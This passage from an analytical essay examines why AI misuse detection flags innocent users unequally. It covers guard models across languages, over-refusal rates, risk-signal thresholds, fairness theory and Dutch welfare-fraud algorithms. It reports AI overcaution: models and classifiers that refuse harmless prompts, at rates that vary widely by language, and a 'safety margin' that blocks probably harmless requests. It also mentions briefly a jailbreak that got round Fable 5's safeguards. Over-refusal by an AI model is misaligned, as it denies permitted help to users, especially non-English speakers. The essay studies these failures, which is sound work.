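All four did worse outside English. Three of them are commercial services, so this is some of the most direct evidence of unequal performance in products that companies use. But the scores don't show how much of the drop comes from flagging harmless prompts and how much from missing harmful ones. Another guard model labeled these two sets, so the scores partly measure agreement with that model. The comparison also doesn't show that OpenAI bans accounts based on its moderation service.

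PolyGuard had three people per language judge a sample of its own test prompts. The majority nearly always gave a translation the same label as the English original, so the translations seem to have preserved the harm. The annotators agreed with one another much less about whether a given text was harmful, so a very precise error rate on such a test would be misleading.

A very low F1 score can make the direction of a model's errors fairly clear. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports that the guard model WildGuard scored 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic on a set of toxic and harmless prompts. If at least half of those prompts were harmful, WildGuard missed at least four-fifths of the harmful ones in Arabic, however many harmless ones it flagged. Llama Guard 3's scores were much closer, at 50.0 in English and 46.6 in Arabic, but mainly because it did badly in English too.

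Qwen (2025) also reports F1 scores for Qwen3Guard, which labels text safe, unsafe or controversial. Users choose whether controversial text counts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 90.0 on English prompts, but this average uses whichever mode did better on each test, whereas a service has to choose a mode before it knows which kind of prompt will arrive. On one test, strict mode scored 91.4 and loose mode 76.0, while on another, strict mode scored 68.9 and loose mode 82.8.

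Whether "controversial" ratings count as flags can affect the error rate far more than the user's language does. In the hate-speech comparison, the small Qwen3Guard flagged 40% to 50% of harmless sentences in ten languages when only "unsafe" counted, and 78% to 85% when "controversial" counted too.

Qwen's training data may help explain the uneven misses. Chinese and English make up almost half of the 1.19 million examples, and Arabic makes up about 5%. The report names 13 languages, which don't include Hindi. The model supports 119 languages and dialects, but all the unnamed ones together make up less than 6% of the examples. The developers found that doubling the proportion of safe examples made the model more permissive. If that proportion differs between languages, the model could be stricter in some than in others, as in the early version of HaloGuard.

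### When the rules are in another language

Some guards check whether a text complies with a written policy. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, which draws on projects by Roya Pakzad and Daniel Nissani at Mozilla, tested whether the language of that policy affects their judgments. Three chatbots answered 30 asylum-related questions in English and Farsi, and three guards checked the answers against the same policy in each language.

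One guard, Glider, changed its score by at least two points on a five-point scale in 36% to 53% of cases when only the policy's language changed. The Mozilla researchers ran Glider once, so some of this may be random variation. They ran a guard based on GPT-5-nano three times, and on average it reversed its verdict in 10% to 21% of cases.

GPT-5-nano wasn't consistently harsher on Farsi. Under the English policy, it rejected 11 of 30 English answers from one chatbot, though a human reviewer had accepted them all. It rejected seven of the same chatbot's Farsi answers under the English policy and five under the Farsi policy, while the reviewer rejected two. The samples are far smaller than the 200 cases that Sabadin and colleagues recommend, and the comparison relies on one person's judgement.

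An innocent question can look like misuse. In one case, someone seeking asylum in Croatia asked in Farsi about new rules requiring them to unlock their phone, and mentioned buying another phone and opening new accounts. GPT-5-nano rejected the chatbot's answer as a guide to evading law enforcement. The test checked the chatbot's answers rather than the asylum seekers' questions, but a service that checks both would block the exchange if it flagged either one.

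### Tests that contain only harmful prompts

Many multilingual safety studies send models only harmful prompts and count how often the models refuse. These studies don't measure how often models refuse harmless prompts, so a model that refused every question in Hindi would get a perfect score for Hindi.

The largest such study here is by Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*. They collected 1.9 million answers in ten languages from 61 configurations, which were 16 models with different settings for randomness. To separate the reasons for a failure, they borrowed a method from educational testing, where a wrong answer may mean that the pupil is weak or that the question is hard. Their formula is

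P(safe) = σ(*α*[(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)])

The function σ turns the result into a probability. A model's general tendency to answer safely is *θ*, and *δ* adjusts it for the language. The prompt's difficulty in English is *β*, the difficulty added by the language as a whole is *γ*, and any difficulty specific to that prompt in that language is *τ*. Finally, *α* measures how well a prompt distinguishes safer models from less safe ones.

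Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most in English, although the researchers had expected models to fail most in languages with little training text. Those 22 included all the Grok configurations. Grok gave harmful answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models more often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, so a language that one company's models handle badly may not be especially difficult for another's.

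Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*, but a few bad translations produced extreme results. In one, "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car", so answering the translated request would not be a safety failure.

Grok's lower failure rate in Bengali could mean that it refuses Bengali speakers too readily, but this study can't show whether it does. The study's prompts were supposed to be harmful, yet a language model rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless. One of these asked how to prevent criminals from using one's credit card, and the study counted a refusal to answer it as safe.

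The *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, included some harmless prompts but mainly measured whether answers were acceptable. Government institutes and other public bodies tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Human annotators accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. The models usually did slightly better in English than in other languages, but on privacy questions they did worse in English than in most of the others.

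In the same exercise, a language model that judged the answers disagreed with the human annotators in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 15.0% of Telugu cases. A common reason was that the model accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful advice. If an automated judge makes more mistakes in some languages, those mistakes can account for part of the gap a study finds between languages.

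Refusals are also hard to count. Annotators found that models often avoided a direct "no" in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where it might seem rude. Instead, the models might offer a legal alternative. A program that looks for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would undercount refusals in those languages.

Whether a prompt is harmful can depend on where the user lives. The Cantonese annotators judged answers from the perspective of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has expired. A prompt intended to test for copyright violations was therefore harmless there, and a model would be wrong to refuse it, although the test was designed to reward refusal.

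### Harmless requests that models refuse

Refusal rates for harmless requests are closer to Asha's situation. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested three open models with harmless prompts that closely resembled harmful ones. The table shows the percentage of these prompts that each model refused on safety grounds in six of the languages. For two of the models, it also shows the percentage refused after extra safety training in many languages.

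| Language | Apertus | Apertus after training | Olmo | Llama | Llama after training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Arabic | 7.5 | 0.0 | 44.8 | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| Basque | 22.1 | 0.0 | 13.5 | 22.0 | 4.9 |
| Bengali | 5.2 | 0.0 | 44.3 | 20.8 | 1.1 |
| Chinese | 8.6 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| Czech | 7.0 | 0.0 | 47.9 | 11.3 | 0.0 |
| Dutch | 14.6 | 0.0 | 38.9 | 4.8 | 0.5 |

False refusals vary greatly by language here. Olmo refused nearly half of the harmless prompts in Czech but only a tenth in Chinese. With as few as 100 prompts per language, a difference that large would almost never occur by chance. So not all systems have the fairly even false-positive rates that the larger guard models had in the hate-speech test.

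The models also differ in which languages have the most false refusals. Apertus refused few harmless Bengali prompts, Llama refused some and Olmo refused many. The extra training nearly eliminated false refusals, even in Basque, which was not one of the training languages. A model that refused nothing would also have no false refusals, so the improvement is worthwhile only if the model still refuses harmful prompts.

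Developers of the leading models report similar tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) reports that Mythos rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. Mythos is the same model as Fable, the public version, but without Fable's extra classifiers.

The result therefore doesn't cover the classifiers Asha would encounter. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's classifiers will continue to block some harmless uses as a precaution. They produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to fire than those on Claude Opus 5.

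In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates among recent models. In its June card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that on cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones.

Some results by language are available for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 8*, an outside summary of its system card, gives an over-refusal rate of 0.06%, compared with 0.71% for Claude Opus 4.6. The model responded safely to 97.84% of harmful requests, with minimal differences across seven languages, including Arabic and Hindi. The open guard models treated those two languages very differently from English, though their results come from a different test.

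An over-refusal rate of 0.06% means that about one harmless request in 1,700 is refused. At that rate, a test would need roughly 40,000 harmless prompts in each of two languages to have an 80% chance of detecting that one language's rate was double the other's. Such a difference would hardly matter to most users, provided their questions resemble those in the test.

All these tests look only at the model's answers, so a low refusal rate says nothing about whether the account checks treat Asha fairly.

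### Whether weak comprehension explains the errors

A guard model with very limited Hindi comprehension can't reliably classify Hindi prompts as safe or dangerous. Poor comprehension plausibly explains the small guards' errors, but it is a less convincing explanation for the largest models' errors in widely spoken languages.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives scores on general-knowledge questions in 14 languages for gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model that classifies text according to a policy the user supplies. With the most reasoning allowed, the larger version answered 85.3% correctly in Spanish, 81.6% in Hindi, 72.7% in Swahili and 60.2% in Yoruba. The smaller version scored 79.4% in Hindi and 52.6% in Yoruba. Poor comprehension could therefore still cause many classification errors in Yoruba, but it would probably explain much less of the error in Hindi.

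OpenAI acknowledges that these scores don't measure classification errors. A model can interpret a question about toxins correctly and still have too low a threshold for flagging it. Romanised Hindi might also be harder for a model than the professionally translated Hindi in this test.

Zhang and colleagues checked directly whether Grok's apparently safe answers in languages other than English were signs of confusion, and found that only 2.2% of its answers were. Confusion therefore didn't explain why Grok failed more often in English, though the study tested models older than today's best and used another language model to judge which answers were confused.

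AI agents carry out tasks for a user, and the guards that block their harmful steps show a similar divide. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) translated only the user's request. Some mid-sized open guards then blocked more harmless steps, while the leading companies' models barely changed their decisions.

A service with a strong model may not use it to check every prompt. According to OpenAI's report, reasoning through a policy takes too much time and computing power to apply to everything on a platform, so the company internally uses smaller, faster classifiers to select the content its reasoning model assesses. The reasoning model could still clear Asha's question if a classifier wrongly flagged it, but it would never see a harmful prompt in Hindi that the classifier missed.

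## How separate signals add up to one decision

By now the service has recorded that Asha shares an address, pays with an Indian card and writes in Hindi. A sensible service would ban a user only when several suspicious signals appeared together. This protects innocent users well where such signals are rare, but much less where they are common.

### Two signals out of three

Suppose a service flags any user who shows at least two of three signals: an address with a bad reputation, a card from a different country than the connection, and a prompt with a high risk score. Each signal appears for 5% of innocent users in region A and 40% in region B. The signals are independent, so having one doesn't make a user more likely to have another. If *q* is the chance of each signal, the false-positive rate is the chance of exactly two signals plus the chance of all three:

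FPR = 3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³

This gives a false flag rate of 0.7% in region A and 35.2% in region B. Each signal is eight times as common in region B, but false flags are 49 times as common. The table shows what happens if the service requires fewer or more signals.

| Signals required | False-positive rate, region A | False-positive rate, region B | B compared with A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At least one | 14.3% | 78.4% | 5.5 times |
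| At least two | 0.7% | 35.2% | 49 times |
| All three | 0.01% | 6.4% | 512 times |

A stricter rule flags fewer innocent users in both regions, but a larger share of those it flags are from region B. If 95% of innocent users lived in region A and the service required all three signals, its overall false-positive rate would be only 0.33%, but 96% of the false flags would be on users in region B.

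Real signals usually overlap. In the extreme case, where the same users always show all three signals, every rule in the table flags 5% of innocent users in region A and 40% in region B. Combining the signals then leaves the original eightfold gap unchanged.

### What a fitted model can correct

A service can fit a statistical model to past cases to estimate how much weight to give each signal, instead of just counting signals. This helps when one harmless cause produces several signals. For example, a VPN can give a user an IP address that has a bad reputation and is in a different country from her payment card.

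Suppose each of those two signals appears for 5% of innocent users and 50% of harmful ones, so it is 10 times as common among harmful users. If 1% of users are harmful, the odds that a random user is harmful are 1 to 99. A service that treats the signals as independent multiplies these odds by 10 twice, gets 100 to 99, and concludes that a user with both signals is harmful about half the time. But if the VPN always causes both signals together, the second one adds no information, and the correct odds are 10 to 99, or about 9%. A model trained on enough past cases would discount the second signal.

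The model has more trouble when a signal is stronger evidence of harm in one region than in another. Suppose 60% of harmful users in both regions show a signal, as do 5% of innocent users in region A and 40% in region B. The signal is then 12 times as common among harmful users as among innocent ones in region A, but only 1.5 times as common in region B. If nine in ten innocent users live in region A, a model that pools the two regions will estimate a ratio of about 7, nearly five times too high for region B.

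Correcting this requires giving the model the user's region, or a proxy for it, and enough confirmed cases from that region. A company that withholds the user's country from its model to avoid discrimination may therefore make the mistake harder to fix.

### Counting one signal across many accounts

Another approach is to look at how a single weak signal clusters across accounts. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a method that He and Loh developed at Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company in Southeast Asia. Fraudsters can create fake accounts cheaply, but each merchant account or bank card that collects the money usually needs its own identity check. The method relies on the result, which is that thousands of fake accounts tend to send money to a few merchant accounts or cards.

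A jailbroken phone (one whose owner has removed the manufacturer's restrictions) is weak evidence about a single customer. But if 99% of 1,000 payments to one merchant come from jailbroken phones, that is unlikely to be a coincidence. In a past case of promotion abuse, a weak signal had a precision of 16% when He and Loh used it alone. When they looked for merchants where the signal was unusually concentrated, precision rose above 91%, and the method still caught more than 99% of known fraudsters.

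This could help innocent VPN users, because a VPN alone wouldn't lead to a flag. However, the method depends on what counts as unusual. A simple way to measure this is

*z* = (observed share − expected share) / √(expected share × (1 − expected share) / *n*)

where *n* is the number of customers. Take an honest merchant in region B with 1,000 customers, 40% of whom show the signal. If the service expects 5%, as in region A, the merchant's score is about 51. He and Loh's thresholds in the promotion case were 10 and 40, so this merchant would exceed both. If the service expected 40%, as it should in region B, the score would be zero.

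### Why equal precision can mean unequal error rates

Better models can correct mistaken weights, but they can't make every measure equal across regions when misuse is more common in some than in others. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows why with a short equation.

Take *N* users, of whom a share *p* (the base rate) are harmful. If the service catches a share TPR of the harmful users, it makes *p* × *N* × TPR correct flags. With a precision of PPV, each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. At 50% precision, for example, that is one false flag for every correct one. Dividing the false flags by the (1 − *p*) × *N* harmless users gives

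FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose two regions have a million users each, and in both the service catches 80% of harmful users with 50% precision. In the first region, 0.1% of users are harmful, so the service catches 800 of 1,000 and also flags 800 innocent users, a false-positive rate of 0.08%. In the second, 1% are harmful, so it catches 8,000 of 10,000 and also flags 8,000 innocent users, a false-positive rate of 0.81%. A flag is equally reliable in both regions, but an innocent user in the second is about ten times as likely to get one.

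The table shows what the service would need to achieve in the second region to match any two of the first region's three figures.

| Figures that match the first region | Misuse caught | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misuse caught and precision | 80% | 50% | 0.81% |
| Misuse caught and false-positive rate | 80% | 91% | 0.08% |
| Precision and false-positive rate | 8% | 50% | 0.08% |

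The service can therefore have equal precision and equal false-positive rates across regions only if it misses far more misuse in one of them. Precision, false-positive rates and miss rates can all match only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) finds the same two exceptions for a related set of conditions. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) points out that equal error rates make one group's flags more informative than the other's, as with the 91% and 50% here.

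Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The philosopher Long (2020) recounts the dispute in *Fairness in machine learning*. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants in a Florida county who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. The tool's maker replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Both claims could be true because the groups' overall rearrest rates differed, at 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Putting these figures into Chouldechova's equation gives similar precision for the two groups, about 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

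The equation doesn't justify every regional gap. In the first section's table, groups A and C had the same base rate, but innocent users were flagged more often in group C, and flags in that group were less often correct. A better detector could have improved both figures. A company that blames a gap on different base rates should therefore be able to show that they differ.

### Fraud experiments with known biases

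In real data, researchers rarely know which bias caused a gap. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (Pombal, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by adding the biases deliberately. The researchers started with more than 500,000 online applications to open an account at a large European bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. They assigned each applicant to an invented group, A or B, and controlled how the groups differed.

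They trained six kinds of model on the first six months of data and tested them on the last two months. The models were logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest (which combines many trees), two other tree-based methods (XGBoost and LightGBM), and a neural network. They trained each with and without access to the applicant's group, on ten versions of the data for each bias, and set the threshold to flag 5% of all honest applicants.

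| What differed between the groups | Typical result for group A |
|---|---|
| Only the size of the groups | No gap on average, but sometimes a large one by chance |
| Fraud was two or four times as common in A | More false flags, fewer missed frauds |
| Two added features revealed fraud less clearly in A | More false flags, more missed frauds |
| The training data labelled some honest applicants in A as fraudsters | More false flags |

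When the groups differed only in their fraud rates, hiding the group from the model or equalising the fraud rates in the data was enough to balance the errors. But when the added features worked less well for group A, the errors were unequal even though both groups had the same fraud rate, and hiding the group widened the gap in false flags.

A likely reason is that a model given the group can rely on the features for group B and largely ignore them for group A. Without that information, it applies what it learned from group B to everyone. Similarly, a detector might learn that VPN use is suspicious in countries where few honest people use VPNs, then apply that to a country where students need them to read foreign newspapers.

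No algorithm was the fairest in every experiment. Random forests gave the most equal results across groups, except when the features worked less well for group A, when they gave the least equal. Pombal and colleagues invented the groups, so their results show what each bias can do, but not how often it occurs in real fraud data or whether it affects any AI service.

### When only flagged accounts get investigated

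The wrong labels in those experiments simulate a real problem. A bank that blocks an application never finds out whether the customer was honest, just like a seller that declines a payment. If the bank records the application as fraud, its next model will learn from that guess. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which cases get a reliable label. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies of it in content moderation, financial auditing, hiring and policing.

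Careful investigation doesn't fully solve the problem if the service investigates only the accounts it already suspects. Suppose misuse is equally common in two regions, at 1% of accounts, and staff can review 1,000 accounts a month. In the first month they review 500 from each region and, by chance, find six cases in region A and four in region B. The service concludes that region A is riskier and reviews only accounts from that region the next month. Staff find about ten more cases there and none in region B. If this continues, after a year the service has recorded about 116 cases in region A and four in region B.

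Comparing rates instead of totals wouldn't necessarily help. Region A's measured rate would settle near the true 1%, while region B's would stay at 0.8% because nobody would check it again. The service would keep reviewing region A, and its records would keep appearing to justify the choice.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and Friedler, 2017) proves that a similar loop can occur when police use the crimes they discover to decide where to patrol. Also using crimes that residents report weakens the loop but doesn't remove it. Chargebacks are the equivalent of these reports in payment fraud, but when somebody asks a chatbot for help with a weapon, there may be no victim to report it.

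*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) describes a related problem with how insurers choose claims to investigate. Insurers usually pick the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud and never check those at the bottom. In simulations, this could prevent a model from ever learning which characteristics really indicate fraud. A model learned correctly when the researchers instead selected claims at random, giving each claim a chance of selection proportional to its predicted chance of fraud. An AI service that did this would have to let staff read some conversations that looked innocent, which would reduce those users' privacy.

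Missing labels can also make a detector look much worse than it is. In a credit card fraud case at Grab, only 17% of the users flagged by He and Loh's method were fraudsters according to police records. After checking the others by hand, He and Loh estimated that at least 87% of the flags were correct. If police in one country investigate more thoroughly than in another, a company could mistake that difference for a difference in the detector's precision.

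It isn't clear how much this affects AI services. An account check that learns from past bans could reproduce their mistakes. Fable 5's biology classifier should be less vulnerable because Anthropic bases the training data on written rules.

### The safety margin around Claude Fable 5

Even if a score is accurate, the service still has to choose a threshold. A simple rule is to flag a user when the expected harm of ignoring her exceeds the expected harm of flagging her:

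threshold = cost of a false flag / (cost of a false flag + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false flag, the threshold for flagging a user is a 1% chance of misuse. Of the users flagged at exactly 1%, 99 out of 100 are innocent.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this choice for cybersecurity. The company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. A jailbreak that makes requests look slightly safer may get only the probably harmless ones through, while the dangerous ones stay blocked.

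A jailbreak soon led Anthropic to block even more harmless requests. On June 12, 2026, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 because it had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then trained a classifier that blocked the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

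A wide margin can affect one group more than others if that group's harmless requests score closer to the threshold. Suppose harmless questions score an average of 10 out of 100 in English and 20 in Hindi, and the scores in both languages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

| Threshold | Harmless English questions flagged | Harmless Hindi questions flagged | Extra flags per 100,000 Hindi questions |
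|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 0.003% | 0.135% | 132 |
| 30 | 2.3% | 15.9% | about 13,600 |

Lowering the threshold shrinks the ratio of flag rates between the languages from 43 to 7, but Hindi speakers get about 100 times as many extra flags as before. A company that tracked only the ratio would think it had made the system fairer.

Real classifiers can have gaps like this. Sabadin and colleagues found one between French and Portuguese in a toxicity classifier they tested. Neither of Anthropic's posts about Fable 5's margin gives false-positive rates by language, so we can't tell from them whether the margin affects Hindi speakers more. Anthropic has since narrowed the margin for biology, but it still sends toxicology requests to a weaker model. Asha's question about the toxin in canned food is therefore close to the boundary in any language, and even a small difference in scores could change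 which model answers it.

### Whether unequal false-positive rates are unfair

Suppose a service's flags are equally reliable in two regions, but it flags more innocent users in the region where misuse is more common. Philosophers disagree about whether this is unfair.

Long argues that it isn't unfair in itself. He imagines a teacher who grades essays from two sections of a class. In section 1, 20 essays deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, while in section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. In each section, 20% of the Bs she gives should have been As. She gives 10 Bs in section 1, two of them wrongly, and 20 in section 2, four of them wrongly. So 10% of the students who deserve an A in section 1 get a B, compared with 40% in section 2.

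Filbert, one of the four in section 2, complains that being in that section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have graded his essay by the same standard there. Long argues that if the members of a group have no reason to prefer being in the other group, the unequal rates are not grounds for them to complain of unfair treatment.

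He also objects that equal rates would require the teacher to raise grades in section 2 or lower them in section 1 just because of how many good essays each section contained. A misuse detector would likewise need a higher threshold in the region with more misuse, so it would flag one user but not another who was equally likely to be harmful.

Long thinks scores are unfair if they overstate the risk for one group. He accepts different thresholds when mistakes hurt one group more, and he treats unequal false-positive rates as a reason to examine a system more closely.

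Asha has a stronger complaint than Filbert does. His essay would be the same in either section, but if Asha moved to Toronto and asked the same questions, she might get a local card and an address she doesn't share, and her risk score would fall, so she has a reason to prefer being in the other group. Long could answer that her real complaint is that the detector is inaccurate, since he agrees that people can object to a process that exposes them to more error than necessary.

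The philosopher Grant calls it "evidentiary unfairness" when disadvantaged people lack the features that would show they are a good risk, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*. An honest customer whose bank doesn't offer billing-address checks has this problem. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) also looks beyond group averages, using causes to judge whether a system distributes the risk of wrong classification fairly.

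Other philosophers defend equal error rates more directly. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari argue that people who are alike in whatever justifies different outcomes should have the same statistical prospects. If only actual misuse can justify a ban, innocent users in Delhi and Toronto should have the same chance of being banned. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen challenges the opposing view that only calibration matters, pointing out that we don't usually consider a hiring process unfair just because it isn't calibrated across groups.

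*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) argues that calibration concerns what to believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns how to treat her. Hellman looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. If a service makes many false flags to avoid a few misses in one region, but does the reverse in another, it may care less about innocent users in the first. Different base rates can also change this ratio, so Hellman treats a difference in the ratio between groups as a reason for suspicion, not as proof. She would rather make the system more accurate, if necessary by letting it use a protected trait such as race to learn which other signals matter for each group. A misuse detector could use region in the same way to learn where VPN use is ordinary.

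There may be no single measure that always settles whether a system is unfair. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, describe one case in which uncalibrated scores are unfair and another in which they aren't, because equal error rates ensure that neither group is worse off. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, treats all such measures as possible evidence of unfairness, whose strength depends on what else is known about the system and its setting.

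The dispute makes little difference for some of the systems described earlier. HaloGuard made more errors of both kinds in Hindi than in English. If misuse were equally common in both languages, its Hindi flags would be correct less often, and a service that treated them like English flags would be unfair by Long's standard too. The dispute matters more where misuse is more common in one group of users than in another. In the example with base rates of 0.1% and 1%, Long could accept a tenfold gap in false flags if the scores meant the same thing in both regions and the thresholds reflected the harm of mistakes. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari would object if only actual misuse could justify treating users differently.

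## Benefit-fraud systems where nationality is on record

To compare its false flags on Indians and Canadians, an AI service would first have to find out each user's nationality. A government often has this information already, because it registers its residents' nationality and country of birth. It also investigates people it suspects of benefit fraud and records the findings, so it can combine the two kinds of record to count false flags by group.

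Few governments have checked whether their fraud models flag some groups too often. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports, says that Rotterdam had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and that France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, also finds comparatively few independent evaluations of systems that governments use. The best evidence comes from the Netherlands.

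Some of the existing figures are only investigation rates, which count guilty and innocent people together. Like the flag totals in the first section's table, they don't show how often innocent members of a group come under suspicion.

### Nationality as an input

The Dutch tax authority used a model to score parents' applications for childcare benefit by the risk that they contained errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that one of the model's inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", as DutchNews.nl (2021) reported.

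The Dutch data protection authority ruled that using nationality as an input to benefit-fraud risk scores was discriminatory. According to *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023), the authority reasoned that this could give applicants without Dutch citizenship higher scores than Dutch applicants. It found breaches of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and data protection law.

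The authority also objected to how the tax office handled records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities. The office should have deleted these records in 2014 but still had them for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). It had used them to assess applications, look for organised fraud and classify risks automatically. The authority considered them unnecessary for all three purposes, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines. In December 2021, the authority fined the tax office €2.75 million. The responsible minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, did not contest the fine, Curaçao Chronicle's *NL* (2021) reported. The tax office later received a record fine of €3.7 million over a fraud blacklist of 270,000 people, many of them wrongly labelled as fraudsters (Associated Press,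 2022).

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Some families fell into debt and poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The 35,000 figure is a count of false accusations. To calculate false-positive rates from it, we would need to know how many innocent parents of each background applied. The count also doesn't separate the effect of the citizenship input from the effects of other inputs or officials' own decisions. So the case shows that a government scored people by nationality and that false accusations fell mostly on migrant families, but not how much the scoring by nationality contributed to that disparity.

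Denmark uses an algorithm called Model Abroad, which draws on nationality, to look for people who have moved abroad while still collecting benefits. According to Amnesty International, it gives priority to people with medium or strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. Fortune (2024) reports Amnesty's finding that 90% of the cases opened because of the algorithm did not involve fraud, so its precision was about 10%. That figure doesn't show that innocent foreigners were flagged more often than innocent Danes, though a model that gives priority to foreign ties would tend to flag them more often.

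Nationality may be a useful clue here, because people with family in Turkey are probably more likely than others to move there. An AI provider could make the same argument for treating a Russian passport as a clue that a user lives in Russia. Amnesty's David Nolan argues that using citizenship directly violates people's right to non-discrimination, and Amnesty wants Denmark to ban such data from its models.

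### Language ability in Rotterdam

Rotterdam used a model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. The inputs included people's mental health history, their relationships and the languages they spoke, according to Lighthouse Reports. The model's scores led to investigations of hundreds of people every year. Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained the model and its training data, and reported in 2023 that the model was biased against women, parents and people whose first language wasn't Dutch. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes write in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the model disproportionately affected migrant mothers in deprived areas.

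Language skill could plausibly predict the result of an investigation without predicting dishonesty. Someone who reads Dutch poorly may misunderstand a form and report the wrong rent. If investigators record such errors, a model trained on those records would give people with poor Dutch higher risk scores. The scores would then partly measure how hard the form is to read. A higher average score for people with poor Dutch is a reason to expect a higher false-positive rate among them, but it isn't a measurement of that rate.

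Rotterdam has since stopped using the model. Van Schie and colleagues write that it stopped in 2023, after the investigation, but according to another account the city last used it in 2021.

### Neutral criteria at the student-finance agency

DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, paid more to students who lived away from their parents, and some students claimed the larger grant while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023, DUO gave everyone who received the larger grant a risk score from 0 to 180, based on their type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents scored higher. DUO never used nationality, country of birth or language to calculate the score.

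Staff then went through the list, starting with the highest scores, and chose whom to check. An outside company visited those students at home or questioned their neighbours. If DUO concluded that a student didn't live at the address, it reclaimed the money and could impose a fine.

*Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), by the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, traced what happened at each step to students with a non-European migration background, meaning those who were born outside Europe or have a parent who was. DUO didn't have this information, so the national statistics office supplied it for groups of at least ten students.

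| Share with a non-European migration background | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All students with the grant | 22% | 39% |
| Students with a high-risk score | 36% | 38% |
| Students chosen for a check | 63% | 69% |

In 2014, students with a non-European background were twice as likely to get a high-risk score as students of Dutch origin. Two of the three scoring criteria, type of education and distance from parents, were proxies for background. Students with a non-European background made up 63% of those on the lowest vocational courses but only 13% of those at research universities. They were 42% of the students living within a kilometre of their parents, compared with 11% of those living at least 50 kilometres away. The third criterion, age, lowered their risk scores because they tended to be older, but not enough to offset the other two.

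In 2019, they were slightly less likely than students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk score, though an unusually large number had no usable score because DUO had no address for their parents. Staff still chose them for investigation 3.6 times as often as students of Dutch origin, down from 6.2 times in 2014.

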